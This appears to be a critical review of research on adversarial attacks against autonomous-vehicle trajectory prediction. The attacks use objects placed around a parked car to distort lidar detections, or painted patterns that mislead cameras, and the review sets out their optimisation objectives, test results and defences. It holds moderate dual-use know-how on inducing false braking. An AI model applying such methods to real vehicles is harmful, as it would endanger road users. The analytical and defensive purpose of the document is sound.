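An attacker who misleads the prediction model by driving has to follow a computed path closely and guess how fast the ego vehicle will be going. Some researchers avoid the first problem by parking the adversarial vehicle. The ego vehicle's detection software estimates a parked car's position in every frame. If those estimates drift, the car seems to move, and the prediction model predicts that it will keep moving.

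Lou and colleagues cause the drift by placing everyday objects around the parked car. The objects add lidar reflections that distort the car's apparent shape, so the detector puts its box slightly in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. Most boxes in their tests moved by less than a metre, but some ended up facing backwards. The attacker does not need to own the parked car.

### Aiming at the ego vehicle's planned path

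Lou and colleagues drove a research car past a parked one to show that a forecast with a large ADE or FDE need not be dangerous. With objects in random positions, the forecast wrongly showed the parked car moving off to the left, away from the test car's path. They then searched for positions that would make the false path cross the test car's planned path, and with those positions the planner selected sudden braking. When the test car approached faster, the same positions no longer produced a threatening forecast.

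Because the parked car stayed still throughout, these examples show that the direction of a false movement can determine whether the planner reacts. They are single examples, so they don't establish how often a wrong forecast is harmless.

The attack therefore minimises the distance between the forecast and the plan. In a slightly simplified form, with $p_k$ for the predicted position of the parked car and $e_k$ for the planned position of the ego vehicle, the objective is

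$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \lVert p_k^{(v)} - e_k^{(v)} \rVert_2\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the error in the detected position and heading, and $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed. A second term keeps $\delta$ close to errors that nearby objects can actually cause. This objective averages the distance over the whole forecast, whereas the false-positive objective that Schumann and colleagues used counts only the moment when the two cars are closest.

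Averaging over speeds makes the attack depend less on guessing the speed correctly. The attack also concentrates on one point along the road, because the view of the parked car from that point is the same at any speed and only the earlier observations differ. This works because the most recent observations affect the models' predictions most. When Lou and colleagues disturbed only the oldest of AgentFormer's five observations, the average distance between forecast and plan fell from 6.3 to 5.9 metres. Disturbing only the newest one reduced it to 3.9 metres, and to 2.7 metres with Trajectron++.

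### What the 63% collision rate counts

Lou and colleagues report a collision rate of up to 63% on 100 nuScenes scenes in which the ego vehicle approaches a parked car. They count a collision when the parked car's predicted outline overlaps that of the ego vehicle at some moment on the ego vehicle's original plan. The parked car never moves and the ego vehicle only replays its recorded drive, so the rate measures how often the attack created a false alarm, not actual crashes. Reaching 63% took up to 2,000 queries to the ego vehicle's software per attack. With 100 queries, the rate was 40%.

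They also measured how the planner responded. With 100 queries, more than half of 400 plans (100 scenes at four speeds) changed in ways they call hazardous, but their criteria are lenient. A plan counts as sudden braking or acceleration if it differs from the original by more than 2 metres along the road. Over a three-second plan, steady braking at less than 0.5 m/s², which passengers would barely notice, is enough to meet that criterion. A sideways difference of 1 metre, about a quarter of a lane's width, counts as a lane change. Some of these plans may have involved violent manoeuvres, but the count doesn't show how many.

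The two results also show that measuring overlap misses some of the planner's responses. If 40% of the forecasts overlapped the plan and more than 50% of the plans changed, then at least 10% of the plans changed without any overlap. A planner that keeps a safety margin would change its plan when a forecast came too close, even without overlap.

### Twenty drives past a parked Tesla

For the main physical test, Lou and colleagues drove a research car past a parked Tesla Model 3. They designed the attack from a drive at 5 km/h and tested it at 5 and 10 km/h, with the Tesla on either side of the road. They counted an attack as successful if the new plan differed from the original by more than 1 metre on average.

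| Attack | Tesla on the left | Tesla on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in random positions | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Positions from a simple random search | 6 of 10 | – |
| Positions from the full method | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The full method succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and random clutter in none, which is good evidence that the positions matter. The evidence that the full method beats a simple search is weaker. On the left side, where both were tested, the full method succeeded 9 times and the simple search 6 times, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

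The full method was also fairly robust to changes in speed. Attacks planned at 5 km/h succeeded in 9 of 10 trials at 5 km/h and 9 of 10 at 10 km/h. Both speeds are close to walking pace, so the experiment does not show whether the attacks would work at 50 km/h. Sideways changes had more effect. When the test car drove 1 metre to the left or right of its planned line, 5 of 10 attacks succeeded. When the objects were misplaced by 10 centimetres, 3 of 5 attacks succeeded, and at 30 centimetres only 1 did.

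In the successful examples that Lou and colleagues show, the planner usually braked suddenly. But the physical danger is small at these speeds. A car at 10 km/h can stop within half a metre, and a driver behind who took a second to react and then braked equally hard would need about 3 metres of space.

It also isn't clear that the test car braked because of the attack. According to the description of the experiment, the car recorded lidar and position data as it drove past, and the researchers then fed the data to the driving software. The sensor data were real, but the braking was probably a plan the software computed from the recording. If so, the test doesn't show what the car would have done next.

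Lou and colleagues expect the effect to fade once the ego vehicle has passed the chosen point. The disturbed observation then becomes part of the history, where it has less influence, and the car may resume normal driving.

### A longer deception, and what an average distance hides

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the attack's effect last. They still aimed for a small average distance between forecast and plan, but optimised the detection error separately for each of five consecutive time steps. They then looked for object positions that would approximately reproduce all five errors. They tested the attack on 50 nuScenes scenes, without a test car.

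At the time step the new attack targeted, the forecast overlapped the ego vehicle's plan in 64% of scenes, compared with 42% for a rerun of Lou and colleagues' attack. Over the three preceding time steps, the share was 38% to 58% for the new attack and 10% to 26% for the old one. A planner that waits for a second threatening forecast before braking would therefore be more vulnerable to the new attack. The test wasn't closed-loop, however, so it doesn't show whether the car would keep braking.

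The attack by Yu and colleagues reduced the average distance to 6.4 metres, 11% lower than the 7.2 metres reached by the earlier attack. They write that the reduction was 47% compared with the earlier attack, but that figure compares how much each attack lowered the distance from its starting value of 8.9 metres (2.5 metres for the new attack and 1.7 for the earlier one).

A low average distance doesn't guarantee that the forecast crosses the plan. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 5 metres per second and a parked car is 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, measured between the cars' centres. Both cars are 1.8 metres wide. Over a three-second forecast with six points, three possible forecasts compare as follows:

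| Forecast for the parked car | Average distance to the plan (m) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 5.1 | No |
| Moves slowly into the ego lane and stops there | 3.8 | Yes, after 2 s |
| Drives towards the ego vehicle at 5 m/s in its lane | 9.2 | Yes, after 1 s |

The head-on forecast is the most alarming, but it has the largest average distance because the two cars are far apart again by the end. An attacker using this objective would prefer the correct forecast to the head-on one. The objective favours the slow pull-out, so it can lead to a false alarm, but it misses some of the worst false alarms.

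The average distance between two cars' centres shows that they collided only if it is very low. If the average is below 1.8 metres, the centres must be less than 1.8 metres apart at some moment, and two cars 1.8 metres wide then overlap whatever their headings. In their main nuScenes tests, Lou and colleagues and Yu and colleagues report averages of 4.7 metres or more for complete attacks. In the test-car trials at 10 km/h, the averages were 4.1 metres with the Tesla on the left and 3.6 metres with it on the right.

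The published results contain several cases where a lower average came with fewer overlaps:

| Comparison | Average distance (m) | Scenes with an overlap |
|---|---|---|
| New attack, search with 10 candidates | 6.4 | 64% |
| New attack, search with 15 candidates | 6.1 | 44% |
| New attack, one time step before the planned moment | 5.2 | 52% |
| Old attack, transferred to AgentFormer | 8.4 | 28% |
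| New attack, transferred to AgentFormer | 7.7 | 26% |

With only 50 scenes, some of these differences may be due to chance, particularly the last one. Yu and colleagues nevertheless call the new attack superior in the transfer test because it reduced the average distance further and changed the plan more. The two attacks did about equally well at causing false alarms.

Their supplement contains an example of a large forecast error with little effect. Yu and colleagues moved the ego vehicle away from the point for which Lou and colleagues' attack was planned. At 1 metre off, the share of scenes with an overlap fell from 42% to 12%, but the forecast was still an average of 15.3 metres from the plan, much farther than without any attack. Since the ego vehicle moved by only 1 metre, the attack must have shifted the forecast by more than 5 metres on average. The plan changed by only 13 centimetres,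 yet this failed attack would count as a success if judged by the size of the forecast error.

The new attack was more robust, with overlaps in 62% of scenes at the same offset. In the test-car trials, half of Lou and colleagues' attacks still worked after a 1-metre sideways shift, but those trials counted changes in the plan rather than overlaps, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The number of overlaps doesn't fully predict how much the planner changes its plan here either. The old attack caused overlaps in 24% of scenes one time step before the planned moment and in 42% at the planned moment, but the average change to the plan fell from 3.8 metres to 1.2 metres.

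### A surface pattern that misleads cameras

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack camera-based detection with a fixed pattern on the adversarial vehicle's bodywork. As the ego vehicle approaches, its viewing angle on the pattern changes, and the detector's bounding box shifts a little further in each frame. The adversarial vehicle, whether parked or moving, appears to drift towards the ego vehicle's path although its real motion is normal.

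The optimisation has two stages. A program first tries out false movements in different directions $u$ and with different shifts per frame $s$, and selects the pair that disturbs the ego vehicle's plan most:

$$(u^*, s^*) = \arg\max_{u,\,s}\ E_{\text{plan}}(u, s)$$

The attack then optimises the pattern so that the detected box moves by approximately the chosen distance and in the chosen direction. Because the objective is the planning error $E_{\text{plan}}$, an error that does not affect the plan does not count towards it. Choosing the movement in the first stage of the attack requires a prediction model and a planner. Ju and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detector but nothing about the later stages of the driving system. This is consistent with that requirement only if the attacker uses substitutes for those stages and the chosen movement also works on the real ones.

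The attack was tested by rendering the pattern onto vehicles in recorded nuScenes images rather than painting a real car. The tests used three detectors and two combinations of tracker, prediction model and planner. For each attack, they measured the average change in the forecast, the minimum distance between the false forecast and the original plan, and the hardest braking within three frames. An attack counted as successful if the braking reached 3 m/s², which is firm but far from an emergency stop.

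On scenes the pattern wasn't optimised for, the attack succeeded in 55% of cases with one combination and 62% with the other. The detected box had moved by only 0.52 metres on average in the third frame, but the forecast changed by about 3 metres. The paper's headline success rate of 87.5% (seven of eight attacks) comes from a much smaller test on vans, where Ju and colleagues optimised and tested the pattern on the same eight scenes.

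These results offer a rare chance to compare a distance-to-plan measure with prediction error. There are six combinations of detector and vehicle type, and the published averages for each show how braking varied with both measures:

| Correlation with the average hardest braking | First combination | Second combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the forecast | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Minimum distance to the plan | −0.93 | −0.96 |

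With the second combination, for example, the attack on SUVs changed the forecast by 2.7 metres with one detector and by 3.2 metres with another. The smaller change caused harder braking (4.4 versus 3.4 m/s²) and brought the forecast closer to the plan (1.3 versus 2.1 metres). There are only six averages, all from attacks that push the forecast towards the ego vehicle. Prediction error would presumably be a worse indicator of braking if some of the attacks pushed the forecast away.

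In two cases that Ju and colleagues describe in detail, the forecast changed by 2.8 metres, close to the average for all attacks, but came very near the ego vehicle's planned path. In the first, the false forecast passed within 18 centimetres of the path, and the ego vehicle braked hard. In the second, the ego vehicle was about to overtake a car that was preparing to turn right. The forecast showed the car drifting left to within 5 centimetres of the planned path, and the ego vehicle gave up overtaking. An attacker who only wants to stay in front could benefit from this without endangering anyone.

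The definition of the minimum distance doesn't specify whether it is measured between the two cars' positions at the same moment or between their paths as a whole. In the second case, a low value could mean that the cars would pass the same place several seconds apart.

It is also unclear how much of the braking the pattern caused, because the results tables have no row for unaltered vehicles or for a random pattern. When Ju and colleagues removed the part of the objective that moves the box, the box moved by only 12 centimetres, but the planners still braked hard in 16% and 23% of cases. The full attack succeeded far more often in the same test, in 58% and 65% of cases, but some of those successes may therefore have other causes.

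### Sensor fusion, filtering and other obstacles

Zhang, Luo and colleagues sort published sensor attacks by the conditions under which an error passes from one stage of the driving system to the next. In Lou and colleagues' attack, the error passes through only if the false lidar detection prevails when the car combines its sensor data, and if the false forecast can disturb the car's plan in that traffic scene. Zhang, Luo and colleagues rate the attack's precision and its persistence over time as medium.

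Combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, may be the biggest obstacle to these attacks. Lou and colleagues' system detects vehicles with lidar alone, and Ju and colleagues' detectors use only cameras. In a car with both, the camera would still show a parked car in its true position, and a printed pattern wouldn't affect the lidar. Sensor fusion doesn't make a car safe, because other attacks have misled both sensors at once or made the misled sensor's data outweigh the other's. But researchers had evaluated only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection and localisation reviewed by Zhang, Luo and colleagues against a system with sensor fusion.

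Production-style software can also discard the false movement. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Apollo smooths observed paths before prediction and may skip prediction for objects that move too slowly. They conclude that it would make no forecast for the parked car in Lou and colleagues' attack. That seems likely if the false movement is small, but the attack is designed to make the car appear to move, so the outcome depends on its apparent speed and would need to be tested on Apollo.

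Even a moving vehicle must be close and on a road without clear lane markings before Apollo uses the kind of neural prediction model that these attacks target. Otherwise, the lanes largely determine the forecast, so an attack on a well-marked road would also have to overcome the lanes' influence.

Lou and colleagues tested several defences on 400 attacked scenes:

| Defence | Forecasts that overlap the plan | Cost |
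|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – |
| Retraining the prediction model on attacked inputs | 35% | FDE in normal traffic rises from 2.18 to 2.22 m |
| Checking whether heading changes are physically possible | 25% | Little computation |
| Averaging out errors by adding randomness to the detector | 18% | Five runs of the detector |

The heading check works because the detected box sometimes turns round between frames, which no car can do. It flagged 44.5% of the attacked scenes and replaced the suspicious observations with ones from a bicycle model. A stricter version might catch more, because this one allows a steering angle of 1 radian (57 degrees), far more than ordinary cars can manage. If a car seems to be moving at 5 m/s and the frames are half a second apart, the check permits a turn of almost 90 degrees between them, which would require over 15 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Lou and colleagues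 don't report how often the check flags normal traffic.

### False forecasts without a disguised vehicle

An error in the ego vehicle's estimate of its own position can also corrupt a forecast. An attacker might cause such an error by interfering with satellite navigation, which would not require an adversarial vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues simulated an error of less than 1 metre. All the observed paths shifted, because the ego vehicle uses its estimated position to place everything it detects. In one nuScenes scene, the forecast then showed another vehicle accelerating towards the ego vehicle.

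In another simulation, they made a nearby car's label switch between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracking software started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and, after half a second, dropped the old one along with the car's history. The new track was too short for a prediction, so the car had no forecast. The planner might then fail to prepare for a real cut-in. Neither ADE nor the distance from forecast to plan can measure this missed conflict, because there is no predicted path.

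Both are demonstrations on single scenes with errors inserted by hand. They show that the software is sensitive to such errors, but not that an attacker could produce them reliably in traffic.

### From a research car to a vehicle in service

In the test-car trials, unlike in tests on recorded traffic, the attack had to work despite real lidar noise, small changes in speed between drives and imperfect placement of the objects. In simulation, researchers choose the size of these disturbances and may underestimate them. The attack still changed the car's plan in most of the repeated drives, so it is hard to dismiss as a product of the simulation.

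The trials favoured the attacker in other ways. Lou and colleagues planned and tested the attack on the same car, so the sensor, its mounting position and the software were identical. They also had full knowledge of the detection, tracking and prediction models. When they planned the attack with Trajectron++ and tested it on AgentFormer in recorded scenes, at most 31% of forecasts overlapped the plan, even though the detector was the same. Ju and colleagues' pattern hardly transferred between detectors. In the third frame, it moved the box by 43 to 68 centimetres on the detector it was designed for, but by at most 13 centimetres on a different one.

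None of these experiments used a vehicle in commercial service, so they don't show directly how one would react. The research car ran PIXOR, a lidar detector from 2018, and Trajectron++ from 2020. Ju and colleagues name Tesla's driving system as an example of the modular, camera-based design they attack. But Axios lists Tesla among the companies building end-to-end systems, which may have no separate forecast to corrupt.
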